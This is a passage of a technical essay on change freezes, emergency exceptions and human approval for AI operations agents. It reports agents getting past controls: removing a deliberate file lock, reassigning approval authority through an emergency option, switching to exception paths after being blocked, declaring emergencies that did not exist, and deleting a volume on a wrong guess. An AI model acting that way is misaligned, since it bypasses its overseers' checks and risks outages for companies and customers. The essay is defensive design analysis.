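A company can also enforce a freeze closer to the running system, with an admission rule in Kubernetes, which many companies use to run services across a cluster of machines. Kubernetes receives every request to change the cluster through a single interface. After the credential check, admission rules can reject a request before Kubernetes saves the change. The rules cover people, pipelines and agents, but only when they change something inside the cluster, and the database and network settings may be outside it. If the rule runs as a separate service, the company must also decide what happens when that service is down. Kubernetes can refuse the changes the rule covers, which may block a repair, or accept them without enforcing the freeze.

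Suspending write permissions stops a change at the system that would carry it out. On AWS, an administrator can deny chosen operations from a given time, and this denial overrides an account's other permissions. Such a rule covers more routes than the others do. It can also cause outages, because production systems constantly change themselves, for example by adding servers when traffic rises or renewing the certificates that secure connections. If a retailer blocks all changes on its busiest day, the checkout may run out of capacity. The administrator has to exempt these automatic changes, and each exemption leaves a route through the freeze.

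A company can also apply a freeze to its agents alone. *ARBITER* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can only propose changes, as in Google's. Ordinary software checks each proposal against a list of allowed actions, a list of forbidden targets and limits on the size of the change. Adding the checkout service to the forbidden targets would freeze it for the agent while engineers kept their access.

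*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) puts a similar layer between agents and the test systems they operate. The layer checks the target of every change and records forbidden attempts, and a single forbidden attempt halves the agent's score for the run. Logging refusals would be useful in production too, because a company could see how often its agent tries to break a freeze.

A technical control can enforce a freeze only if the agent cannot remove it. In Lim and Neo's experiment, the agents could often undo the read-only lock. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised that someone had protected the file deliberately, cleared the protection and carried on. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Gemma 4 26B needed approval from a person with authority over some code. It used an emergency option to give that authority to a reviewer who had already approved the change. An agent's credential therefore must not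 let it edit the calendar, the pipeline's rules or its own permissions. An emergency option that requires only a typed reason will not stop an agent either, because the agent can always supply one.

### One change by three routes

Suppose the retailer's freeze starts at 00:00 on Friday 27 November 2026, the day after Thanksgiving, and the retailer has set up all four mechanisms. The checkout servers run in a Kubernetes cluster, but their settings are in a separate store at the cloud provider, and the servers reread them every minute. The change each time is to restore the previous week's settings.

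At 00:10 on Friday, the agent submits the change to the pipeline. The gate detects the freeze and skips the deployment.

The agent then sends the change directly to the cloud provider's interface with its own credential. The request bypasses the pipeline, so the gate doesn't stop it. The admission rule doesn't apply either, because the settings are outside the cluster, so only the denied write permission blocks the request.

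The third change comes from a pipeline that an engineer started on Thursday afternoon, with its deployment job delayed until 00:30 on Friday. GitLab evaluates a job's rules when it creates the pipeline. There was no freeze on Thursday, so GitLab included the job, and it runs on Friday unless its own script checks for the freeze. If the engineer had instead scheduled a new pipeline for 00:30, GitLab would have evaluated the rules then and skipped the job. But the provider checks permissions when the job's request arrives, so the denial still blocks the change.

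| Mechanism | Pipeline, 00:10 Friday | Direct call, after 00:10 Friday | Job queued Thursday, runs 00:30 Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change calendar alone | Does not block | Does not block | Does not block |
| Pipeline gate | Blocks | Not on this route | Blocks only if it checks again at 00:30 |
| Admission rule in the cluster | Not on this route | Not on this route | Not on this route |
| Denied write permission | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

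If the retailer kept the settings inside the cluster, the admission rule would check all three changes, since each would have to go through the Kubernetes interface.

An agent may well try the first two routes in this order. In 52 of the 178 violations sampled in *Unfinished-Bench*, the agent tried the normal path, found it blocked and took the exception path, which was the most common pattern. If a retailer has only a pipeline gate, it might therefore stop the agent at 00:10, and the agent might change the settings by another route a minute later.

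Denying write permission at midnight also leaves gaps. If the pipeline's account is exempt, the queued job still succeeds. A signed token issued at 23:55 may keep working until it expires. Midnight in universal time (UTC) is 19:00 on Thursday in New York, so an administrator who sets the freeze for midnight UTC instead of midnight in New York would start it five hours early. If a change is halfway through at midnight, the denial can leave some servers with the old version and others with the new one.

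### The case against freezes

One objection to a freeze is that it postpones risk and concentrates it. Suppose a team normally releases six changes a day, each with a 1% chance of causing a failure. On an ordinary day, the chance of at least one failure is about 6%. After a freeze of ten working days, sixty changes are waiting, and if the team releases them together, the chance is about 45%. The expected number of failures is the same as with daily releases, but whoever investigates a failure has sixty possible causes to consider instead of six. Coding agents can make this worse if they keep producing changes during the freeze.

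Defenders of freezes can reply that the team need not release everything at once, and that a freeze is meant to control when changes happen. A failure in the second week of January costs a retailer far less than one on the day after Thanksgiving. This is a good reply if the team spreads out the backlog.

How many outages a freeze can prevent depends on what causes them. According to Tian and colleagues, a 2022 study of a large cloud service by Ghosh and colleagues found that bugs in code and configuration caused 39.5% of high-severity incidents and deployment problems caused another 13.2%. The rest came from sources such as failing infrastructure, outside dependencies and authentication, most of which a freeze would not remove. A freeze would not prevent all the bug-related incidents either, because a bug released beforehand may appear only when holiday traffic arrives. On these figures,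 a complete freeze could have prevented at most about half of the serious incidents at that service, and probably fewer.

The other objection is that a freeze delays repairs. Even where a company allows exceptions, every minute spent finding someone to grant one adds to the outage. The harm from the delay also depends on whether the blocked repair would have worked. There is some evidence on whether agents' repairs work.

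In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 faults to repair in live test systems. A repair passed only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the fault, and the agent stayed within its permitted scope. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time. Fu and colleagues also cite a separate database test in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. *SRE-Marathon* deliberately sets a much harsher pace than normal operations, with about sixty faults arriving within an hour. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents almost never completed a repair while the fault was still active.

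On these results, even the best agent in *Incident-Arena* would have failed about a third of the repairs, and some failures made things worse. Blocking an agent's repair therefore does less harm than blocking an experienced engineer's, provided an engineer is available. This favours a freeze that withdraws the agent's write permission but leaves the on-call engineer's in place. The agent could still investigate and propose a repair. But if the engineer doesn't answer a call at night, the checkout stays down until someone responds.

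## Emergency exceptions to the normal rules

A retailer that freezes changes to its checkout service for the sales season still needs a way to repair the service when it fails. An emergency-change procedure allows faster approval by skipping some of the usual checks, so the company has to decide which checks it can skip and who may start the procedure.

### What the procedure leaves out

An emergency change requires two decisions that are easy to confuse under pressure. The first is whether there is an emergency, meaning that waiting for ordinary approval would do more harm than acting early. The second is whether to approve a particular repair. Often the incident commander or the service's manager declares the emergency and a senior on-call group approves the repair, but at a small company one person may do both. The decisions require different knowledge. For example, any customer can tell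 that the checkout is down, but it takes an engineer to judge whether restoring last week's settings will fix it.

The procedure saves time mainly by skipping steps that involve waiting. The full change board does not meet, other teams get no advance notice through the change schedule, and most of the paperwork is done later. Teams also test less. Yuval Itzchakov, a security company's technology chief, says that emergency patches reach core infrastructure within hours, "often without the full testing cycle" (quoted in Vicens and Anand, 2026, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages*).

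Other checks take seconds or minutes, and there is little reason to drop them. The system can still verify who is making the request and log it, and a second person can still approve it. The engineer can write down how to undo the change before making it, and try the change on one server before the rest.

Approval for a single repair ends when the repair is complete. An exception that lifts a rule such as a change freeze needs a specified end. It is safest to end the exception at a fixed time or when the incident closes, whichever comes first, because people forget to close incidents.

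After an emergency change, reviewers ask whether there really was an emergency, whether the change worked, and whether it should stay. Many emergency repairs are workarounds that nobody would have approved as permanent changes. If the reviewers reject a change, they can only have someone reverse it. This works for a settings change but not for a deleted database, so a company should postpone approval only for changes it knows how to undo.

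### The wording of two rulebooks

Control CM-3 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, requires an agency to decide which types of change to control, review each proposed change of those types, and "approve or disapprove such changes with explicit consideration for security and privacy impact analyses". The agency must then document its decisions, implement the approved changes, keep records and monitor the whole activity. It must also designate a body, such as a change board, to oversee this process, and specify how often or under what conditions that body meets.

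CM-3 has no separate emergency procedure. It requires approval before a change is implemented, and for the most critical systems it also requires software to block each change until the designated approvals arrive. An agency that wants a faster route has to create one within these rules, for example by designating an on-call officer who can approve repairs alone.

Article 17 of the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which sets technical standards for banks and other financial firms, covers emergency changes. Firms need "procedures, protocols, and tools to manage emergency changes that provide adequate safeguards". They must also have a way to record, reassess and approve such changes, including workarounds and patches, after they are made. The article does not define an emergency, specify who may declare one or set a time limit. It clearly allows approval after the change, but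 it is less clear whether a bank may skip prior approval entirely, since a supervisor could regard some form of it as one of the "adequate safeguards".

Article 17 also requires mechanisms to ensure "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from the functions that request and implement them, with no exemption for emergencies. On a natural reading, the team that runs a bank's operations agent cannot approve the agent's repairs, even after they are made.

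Neither rulebook specifies that a human must request the change. CM-3 refers to proposed changes without mentioning who proposes them, and one of its optional additions has software implement changes automatically. Article 17 refers to functions, and Article 20 of the same regulation requires firms to identify the "natural persons and systems" that access their information. An agent with its own identity can fit both schemes. However, some related EU provisions are written for people. Article 19 requires firms to inform staff about security policies and ensure that they follow them, but it has no equivalent requirement to ensure that an agent has received a policy.

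It is harder to say whether a second AI agent could be the independent approver. If the same team runs both agents on the same model, they are hardly separate functions, even though they are separate programs, and they may make the same mistakes. Google applies a similar principle to software development. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that the agent that generates code must be strictly isolated from the agent that defines tests for that code or reviews it, so that one agent's bias does not carry over to the other.

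### Agents that declare their own emergencies

Suppose the retailer's enforcement point lets the agent change the checkout settings during the freeze whenever an incident is open for that service, and the agent can also open incidents. The agent sees a burst of errors, opens an incident and submits its repair with the incident's number. The enforcement point finds the open incident and allows the change. The condition was supposed to limit the agent, but the agent satisfied it by itself. This can happen without any deception, because an agent that wrongly believes the checkout is failing will also open an incident.

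The same problem arises with severity. If a company gives its agent more freedom in major incidents and the agent can raise an incident's severity, it can increase its own powers. Google's AI Operator, by contrast, needs no approval in minor incidents, so it might avoid human review if it could mark a serious incident as minor.

In the *Unfinished-Bench* experiments, several models used emergency options when there was no emergency. A company that lets its agent declare emergencies is relying on the model to judge correctly whether there is one.

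Google's control service, Actus, checks before a repair that the action targets an open incident. This stops an agent from changing production when no incident exists, and it gives reviewers a record that connects each change to a reason. But it leaves several matters open:

- The incident may be a false alarm, or one that somebody fixed an hour ago and forgot to close.
- The action may relate to the incident without addressing its cause.
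- Waiting for a person might do less harm than acting.
- The requester may itself have opened the incident.

The Google paper does not specify who may open an incident, but AI systems at Google already report outages. One of them, Detectr, monitors social media posts, support requests and product forums for signs of trouble, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe it as the primary means of escalation for many outages. They also list updating an incident's status among the functions available to Google's agents. This does not show that an agent at Google can unlock its own repairs, but the open-incident check would not prevent it from doing so.

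A more helpful safeguard in Actus applies when an agent asks to act without approval. If Actus finds an elevated risk or an abnormal state in production, it sends the request to a human engineer. The agent therefore has less freedom as an outage worsens, which is the opposite of how an emergency exception works. This presumably works for Google because it has engineers on call around the clock, but at a retailer whose only engineer is asleep, the same rule would leave the checkout down.

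Requiring a human to declare the emergency prevents the agent from granting itself emergency powers, provided the agent cannot use that person's login. The person does not need to be an engineer. For example, a duty manager can confirm that an online shop's checkout has failed by trying to place an order, without relying on the agent's report. Reviewing the repair is harder, and people often do it badly under time pressure. The weakness of this rule is that the company must always have someone awake who is authorized to declare an emergency.

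Independent monitoring can provide evidence at any hour. For example, a program outside the retailer's systems could attempt a test purchase every minute, and the enforcement point could unlock a small set of repairs after five consecutive failures. The agent must not be able to edit the program, its results or the threshold. The test should also measure harm to customers. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that unusual readings often have harmless explanations, such as a product launch or an ordinary shift in traffic, which software can mistake for a failure. Customer complaints are more direct evidence of harm, but anyone can post a false one.

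Even with a reliable monitor, the agent's own work can trigger the emergency exception. If the agent restarts the checkout servers for a routine reason and the test purchases fail as a result, the monitor correctly detects the failures and unlocks the emergency repairs. The enforcement point could guard against this by checking the change log and calling a person if the failures began just after the agent made a change.

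### A 60-minute exception for one service

The retailer's freeze begins at 00:00 on Friday 27 November, and the cloud provider denies the agent permission to change anything. At 02:00 customers can no longer pay, and by 02:05 the outside monitor has recorded five failed purchases in a row. The on-call engineer does not answer, but the duty manager does. She tries an order, sees it fail, and declares an emergency at 02:10.

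Giving the agent an extra permission would not be enough, because the freeze's denial overrides permissions. The exception has to go into the denial itself. The duty manager starts it from a form that engineers prepared before the season, and the agent cannot edit it. The form exempts one identity (the agent's) for one service (the checkout) and two operations (restoring saved settings and restarting servers), until 03:10. The agent then makes these requests:

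| Time | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 02:12 | Restore last week's checkout settings | Allowed |
| 02:31 | Raise the connection limit on the orders database | Refused: different service |
| 02:40 | Delete the checkout's stored shopping baskets | Refused: operation not on the list |
| 03:08 | Restart twelve checkout servers in turn, taking six minutes | Refused: would run past 03:10 |
| 03:15 | Put back the settings replaced at 02:12 | Allowed only if the exception keeps undoing open for longer |

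The request at 02:31, to raise the connection limit on the orders database, is the difficult one. Restoring the settings has helped, but half the purchases still time out, and the agent finds that the checkout is waiting for connections to the database. Its diagnosis may be correct, but the warehouse and the refunds desk use the same database and will also stop working if the higher limit exhausts its memory. The duty manager confirmed that the checkout was broken, but nobody has considered the risk to the warehouse and the refunds desk.

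Checking only for an open incident would have allowed this request, because the action targets the incident. The narrower exception does not allow it, so the checkout stays half broken until someone responsible for the database replies. In the meantime, the agent can send that person its evidence and the exact change it proposes. If they agree, they can grant a separate exception for the database. Extending the first exception would be quicker, but it would leave the decision to someone who does not know what else depends on the database.

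Even if the exception covers only one service, a change the agent makes there can still affect others. The permitted repair at 02:12 may have caused the shortage of connections, for example if the older settings make each server open more of them. A company can only reduce this risk by working out beforehand how each permitted repair affects neighbouring systems.

An enforcement point that checks only the time would accept the restart at 03:08 and then stop it at the 03:10 deadline, with about a third of the servers done, unless it let operations already under way finish. It also makes sense to let the agent undo its own changes for some time after 03:10, since a bad repair may take a while to show. Any new repair after the deadline needs a new declaration from someone other than the agent, which could otherwise keep extending the exception past its 60-minute limit.

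### Break-glass access

An approved exception does not help if the outage has also taken down the login service. Many companies therefore keep a break-glass account, which has broad powers, works without the normal login, and is meant only for such cases. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass.

Typically, the company keeps the emergency account's key in a safe or in a digital vault that does not depend on the ordinary login system. Opening the vault alerts the security team immediately. The systems record everything the account does, ideally in a log that the account cannot alter. After the emergency, staff replace the key and a reviewer goes through the log.

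EU banks must also apply least privilege to emergency access, giving each user no more access than the task needs. Article 21 of the European Union regulation requires them to assign this access when someone needs it or for a specific occasion, and to withdraw it without undue delay once it is no longer necessary. They must also be able to identify which user performed each action, so a break-glass account that several engineers share needs a vault that records who opened it. Under SP 800-53, agencies similarly disable or remove emergency accounts automatically after a set period, though activating one may bypass normal authorisation.

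Break-glass access suits people better than agents. An engineer who uses a break-glass credential knows that colleagues will ask her about it afterward, which discourages casual use. There is no good reason to expect the same restraint from an agent. The credential also has to be powerful and work when other systems are down, so it resembles the token that Cursor's agent found at PocketOS. A freeze usually has to exempt the break-glass account, in which case an agent with the credential is exempt too.

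Excluding the break-glass account from an agent's own permissions is not enough to keep the agent from using it. If an engineer logs in with that account on a computer where an agent is running under her name, the agent may be able to use the same session. It is safer to log in from a separate machine with no agents on it.

### The November 2026 outages

In November 2026, several US officials attributed outages at banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) to hurried changes. On 16 November, a fault at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, delayed customers' payments and transfers. The next day, a network that the NSA uses for classified communication went offline.

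*A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the team of Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked both the NSA outage and the "banking outages" to botched security patches. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a similar account from the Washington Sun, which Stanciuc's publication had not verified. The Sun's three unnamed sources said that bank executives and the NSA had given members of Congress this explanation. According to the sources, banks and agencies had used AI models to search their own systems for flaws, then hurried to fix what the models found because attackers have similar tools. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave a milder version in an interview summarised in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026), saying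 companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before.

Patching has increased. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Stanciuc cites. Bank of America said in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

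The evidence that patches caused these particular outages is much weaker. JPMorgan blamed a software bug. eju.tv's *Los bancos se apresuran a blindarse por temor a una oleada* (2026), a repost of a Russian outlet's summary of a Bloomberg report, says that an update to the bank's mainframe computers failed and the bank had to withdraw it. This fits the officials' explanation, but this third-hand account does not specify that the update was a security patch. Daily Sabah's *Tech outages are piling up. Could this be new normal?* reported that the NSA said its network went down "during scheduled routine maintenance". Scheduled work is not an emergency change, although it can include patches that nobody had time to test properly.

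Fewer banks may also have had outages than the phrase "banking outages" suggests. Forlini lists outages at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. But Daitzman, in *A Week of Failures Exposes America's Digital Fragility*, reports that Bank of America said its own systems were working normally, while Wells Fargo acknowledged technical problems. JPMorgan said its fault could delay transactions with other banks, so it may have caused some of the trouble those banks' customers had. The head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, called the JPMorgan outage "an isolated incident". His agency planned to verify what it had been told.

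Later reporting did not settle the cause. About a week afterwards, WSB Radio's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, an ABC News report, quoted Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who was "fairly confident" that the push to fix flaws was mainly responsible but acknowledged there was "no smoking-gun explanation". Vasant Dhar of New York University said nobody had fully explained anything. The same report attributes the halt to US flights on 13 November to the replacement of old copper cables, which flooded an older system with data. Microsoft's outage that month came partly from a defect in an earlier network fix. Analysts at Forrester, a research firm, rejected the idea of a common attack and called the outages "ordinary failures inside extraordinarily complex systems", according to ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech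 outages*. On this evidence, hurried patching is a plausible but unproven cause of the JPMorgan and NSA outages.

In these accounts, AI found flaws. None of them describes an agent installing a patch, and Bank of America's hiring suggests that patching there still takes a lot of human work. The outages are therefore poor evidence about what happens when agents change production systems. They are more relevant to the emergency procedure, because AI can now find flaws that need urgent fixes faster than people can test the fixes. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the AI "may not know what else breaks when you fix it", and that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects.

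Replacing that person with an agent would speed up installation but would not supply the missing knowledge. It could also bring back the problem of self-declared emergencies in a form that is harder to detect. If one agent finds a flaw, rates it as critical and installs the patch under the emergency procedure, its own rating gave it the authority to install the patch. Monitoring can't confirm the emergency, because a service with an unpatched flaw usually works normally until someone attacks it.

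Evidence of exploitation can help separate urgent patches from the rest. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told Vicens and Anand that about 100,000 flaws had become public in 2026 and that 1,363 of them, roughly 1.4%, were known to have been exploited. That share understates the danger, since some attacks go unnoticed and attackers will exploit other flaws later. Still, it suggests that most flaws do not justify skipping the tests. A company could reserve the emergency procedure for flaws that attackers are already using or can easily reach from the internet, and have someone other than the finder decide which flaws qualify.

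EU banks already have to make distinctions of this kind. Article 10 of the EU regulation requires them to prioritise patches by how critical the flaw is and how exposed and important the affected system is. They also need emergency patching procedures, installation deadlines, and a way to escalate when they can't meet a deadline. A team with an untested patch can therefore escalate instead of installing it just to meet the deadline. But waiting also carries risk. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than a collapse.

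## Human approval during live recovery

An emergency procedure can find an approver quickly, but the approver still has to judge the proposed repair while the outage continues. If the review takes six minutes, customers wait six more minutes, and they gain nothing from the delay if the reviewer approves whatever the agent proposes. Whether approval is worth the delay depends on how often the agent proposes a harmful repair and how often a reviewer would notice.

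### Google's autonomy levels

An autonomy level is a grade that states which steps of a repair the agent performs and which a person performs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels for Google's production systems. Software monitors the systems at every level, and the levels differ in who does the rest:

| Level | Investigates | Approves | Executes | Handles repairs that take several steps |
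|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software |

L2 and L3 differ only in who approves the agent's actions. An L3 agent may act without asking, but it can take only a limited set of actions in well-defined situations, and it often notifies a person. An L4 agent would manage the whole incident, including trying a second repair if the first fails and undoing a repair that makes things worse.

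AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents, so its level depends on the situation as well as the agent. The levels in the table also overlap in practice. AI Operator already tries again when its first repair fails, which is part of Google's description of L4.

When Google's control service, Actus, refers a risky request to a human engineer, it lowers only that request from L3 to L2. Suppose AI Operator submits an L3 request to drain a cell, which means sending traffic away from one group of servers. Google's risk assessment takes into account the time of day, other incidents, software releases in progress and how much more failure the service can have before it misses its reliability target. Draining a cell may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at a regional peak, when the remaining servers have little room for extra traffic, so at the peak Actus would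 hold the action until an engineer approved it.

How often a person must approve a repair depends on where Google sets the threshold. Production is usually abnormal in some way during an incident, so a sensitive check would send nearly every repair to a person, while a lax one would send few. The white paper doesn't report how many requests Actus downgrades.

Google's agents start at L2 and move to L3 for particular situations after sustained success on "Golden" data, which consists of past incidents with repairs that human experts have verified. A proposal counts as correct only if it matches the verified repair exactly, down to the program and version. Some of this data comes from on-call engineers. When an engineer declares an incident under control, the system suggests what the repair was, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. A tired engineer who accepts a wrong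 suggestion puts an error into the data that Google uses to decide whether an agent still needs approval. Google also manually reviews a varied sample of incidents, which should catch some of these errors.

### Approval in Azure and AWS

Companies that buy an operations agent have fewer levels to choose from. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has two main "run modes". In Review mode, the agent investigates, proposes an action and waits for someone to press Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports what it did. The two modes correspond roughly to Google's L2 and L3.

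Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, and a new agent starts in that mode. But each incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a type of alert, has its own mode setting. That setting defaults to Autonomous and overrides the agent's general setting. A customer could see "Review" on the agent's settings page, create a response plan without changing the default, and have the agent repair production systems without asking for approval.

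Review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can still send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval, unless the customer adds separate controls. Only users with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve an action, so the company needs one of them on call.

An administrator may see either of two similar buttons. "Approve action" lets the agent use permissions it already has. "Grant permissions" appears when the agent lacks the necessary access, and pressing it lends the agent the administrator's own permissions. Microsoft names that administrator in the result, so the record shows whose permissions the agent used. But someone woken by an alarm could easily press "Grant permissions" thinking it was "Approve action", and the agent would then be working with an engineer's credentials again.

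AWS's competing product, DevOps Agent, could only investigate until 25 August 2026, when AWS let it make changes. It has no equivalent of Autonomous mode for these changes, and an operator must approve each one. Takayama (2026) describes and tests this arrangement in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. The customer first gives the agent a role that limits its permissions. AWS's ready-made role allows almost everything except managing accounts and identities. But when the operator approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials that work only for that operation on the resources involved.

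AWS also limits the agent to a list of operations. The agent rejects requests to delete resources, for example, even if its role allows the deletion and the operator has approved it. The operator has to delete them with her own credentials.

Takayama's tests show that a fixed list can prevent an agent from making a repair. In the first, Takayama cut off a demonstration database by removing a firewall rule. The agent investigated and produced a repair plan, but it could not carry it out because adding a firewall rule was not on AWS's list. In the second test, the fault was in a network route. Takayama pressed Approve, the agent added the route, and the application recovered.

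| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes without approval | Yes, in Autonomous mode | No |
| Who approves | An SRE Agent Administrator | The operator |
| Available operations | Any command in Azure's command-line tool | Only those on AWS's list, with no deletions |
| Credentials for a change | The agent's own, or an administrator's on loan | Temporary, for the approved operation only |

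Microsoft presents the range of available commands as an advantage, and it may be one during an unusual outage. But because the product blocks fewer commands, the approver has to catch more mistakes.

AWS also documents a slower route, in which a second AI tool writes the repair as a proposed code change, a developer reviews it, and the deployment pipeline applies it once the developer accepts it. The developer sees every altered line, and the company can undo the change through the version history. This suits a lasting fix, but few companies would want to wait for it while the checkout is down.

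### What the approver needs to see

An approver needs to know the target, the exact action, its predicted effect and the way back. For the retailer's checkout, a complete request might contain the following:

- **Target:** the settings of the live checkout service, currently version 42.
- **Action:** replace version 42 with version 41, saved last week.
- **Predicted effect:** all twelve servers load the old settings within a minute, and payments should resume. Discount codes added this week will stop working.
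- **Way back:** reapply version 42, which also takes about a minute.

A person can contribute most on the sentence about discount codes, because the duty manager probably knows that the retailer is advertising one of those codes on television this weekend, and the agent may not.

Microsoft's sample request includes the application's name, a proposed restart and a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, but no instructions for reversing the change. This matters little for a restart, which leaves settings unchanged, but an approver should not have to guess whether a change is reversible. AWS includes steps for checking and reversing a repair in its agent's plans.

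The target and action shown to the approver should come from the request that the software will execute, because an agent's own summary is less reliable. The agent at PocketOS wrote afterwards that it had guessed its deletion would affect only the staging environment. An approver who had seen only "delete the staging volume" would have had no reason to object.

Google requires any tool its agents use to offer a dry run, which simulates the action and estimates its blast radius (how many systems or users it could harm). A dry run can list the servers that a restart will affect, but it is less likely to predict what other companies' systems will do when those servers are unavailable for a minute.

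An accurate prediction can also leave out the main risk. In one of Microsoft's demonstrations, a web application could not reach its database because someone had disabled public access to the database server. The agent re-enabled public access and added a firewall rule. According to Microsoft, the people involved contributed "just approval clicks". The application recovered, but in a real company the security team might have disabled public access on purpose. An approver told only that the change will restore the connection can't weigh the outage against the risk of exposing the database.

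### When an approval should lapse

Suppose the agent asks at 02:12 to replace version 42 of the checkout settings with version 41, and the duty manager approves at 02:18. In the meantime, the on-call engineer has saved version 43, which contains her own partial fix. If the agent now carries out the approved change, it will erase her work, even though the duty manager's decision was reasonable for version 42.

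*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a monitor that holds an agent's requests and checks them against earlier events before releasing them. In the main example, an incident-response agent requests a destructive repair. The monitor allows it only if someone gave approval within the last six steps and the agent saved a checkpoint, a copy it can return to, within the last three. Each attempted action and each completed action counts as a step.

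In the normal run, the approval was five steps old when the agent requested the repair, and the monitor allowed it. In another run, the approval was seven steps old, and the monitor blocked the repair. Ferrando also tried 35 combinations of approval age and checkpoint age, and the monitor followed its rule, releasing the repair only when both were within their limits. Ferrando chose the limits, six for approval age and three for checkpoint age, as illustrations, not as recommendations for real incidents.

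Counting steps doesn't track whether production has changed. An agent that reads a lot of logs after getting approval can use up its six steps although nothing in production has changed. In the checkout example, the approval would still count as fresh after the engineer's change, because she made it outside the agent's workflow. A limit in minutes would have the same weakness.

An approval works better if it is valid only while the facts the approver relied on still hold. For example, the agent could ask to replace version 42 with version 41 only if version 42 is still current. Kubernetes and many storage systems can enforce such a condition as part of the change itself. If the check ran separately beforehand, someone could save version 43 between the check and the change. Some relevant facts, such as how much traffic the servers are handling, have no version number, so a short time limit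 is still useful as a second condition.

Approval for one incident should not carry over to another. Ferrando tested this with an agent that had approval for incident A and then tried to send an outside report about incident B. A monitor blocked the report when it tracked the incidents separately and allowed it when Ferrando removed the incident labels. The monitor also ignored claims of approval in the agent's own request, because a language model can write that somebody approved an action when nobody did.

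Some products already prevent part of the problem. AWS can link an approval to the paused action that required it. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, has an automatic reviewer whose decisions apply only to the actions it examined. If the user switches to manual approval during the review, the reviewer's decision no longer counts and a person has to decide. These safeguards keep an agent from using an approval for a different action, but they would not detect that an engineer had changed the checkout settings.

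Lapsing approvals also delay the repair, because someone has to approve it again. Systems change constantly during an outage, and if every change cancelled the approval, the repair might never happen. Only changes that affect the repair should cancel its approval, such as a new version of the settings it would modify.

### When approval is worth the wait

A simple calculation shows when approval is likely to do more good than harm. If an outage costs c per minute and the wait for a decision lasts d minutes, the wait costs c·d, whether the proposal is good or bad.

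The benefit comes only from harmful proposals. Let q be the chance that a proposal is harmful, r the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer catches, and H the harm that such a proposal would do. On average, reviewing a proposal prevents q·r·H of harm, so approval pays when:

q·r·H > c·d

In an invented example, an outage costs $10,000 a minute and approval takes six minutes, so the wait costs $60,000. One proposal in twenty is harmful (q = 0.05), and a harmful one costs $2 million. If the reviewer catches half of the harmful proposals, approval prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × $2 million = $50,000 of harm on average, which is less than the wait costs. If she catches 80%, it prevents $80,000 and is worthwhile. Approval breaks even when she catches 60%.

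The result is just as sensitive to the other numbers. A reviewer who catches half the harmful proposals is worth waiting for if she decides in under five minutes. If the agent improves until fewer than 3.75% of its proposals are harmful, the reviewer who catches 80% no longer justifies a six-minute wait. If nobody answers for an hour, the wait costs $600,000, and even a perfect reviewer would be worth waiting for only if a harmful repair would cost more than $12 million.

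Companies therefore have good reason to set separate approval rules for each type of repair. If a bad server restart would cost $100,000, a reviewer who catches 80% of bad restarts prevents only $4,000 of harm per review on average, and the company might do better to approve such restarts in advance. For an action that could destroy the customer database, the potential harm is so large that waiting for approval is almost always right.

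The formula leaves out good repairs that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Suppose she refuses 5% of them, and each refusal prolongs the outage by twenty minutes while the agent or an engineer finds another repair. This adds 0.95 × 0.05 × 20 × $10,000 = $9,500 to the average cost of review. The reviewer who catches 80% is still worth having, but the break-even point rises from 60% to 69.5%.

It also treats r and d as independent, although a reviewer who spends longer on a proposal will probably catch more. It assumes that nobody does anything useful during the wait, when the agent could continue investigating. Finally, it uses averages, but a small company that could not survive losing its database should give that loss more weight than its average cost suggests.

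### How many harmful proposals reviewers catch

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of r for engineers who review an operations agent's repairs during real outages. The available evidence comes from other settings, and most of it gives reason to doubt that r is high by default.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Participants performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations, even though reliable instruments in front of them showed otherwise. An engineer reviewing an agent's repair has more expertise than these participants, but often has less time and no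 second set of instruments open.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of the agent's permission prompts. Some users surely approve without reading, and the figure is often taken as evidence of this, but an approval rate does not show what share of harmful proposals reviewers catch. If 5% of proposals are harmful, a reviewer who refuses 7% may have refused every harmful one and a few good ones, or only good ones. Someone has to know which proposals were harmful to tell these cases apart.

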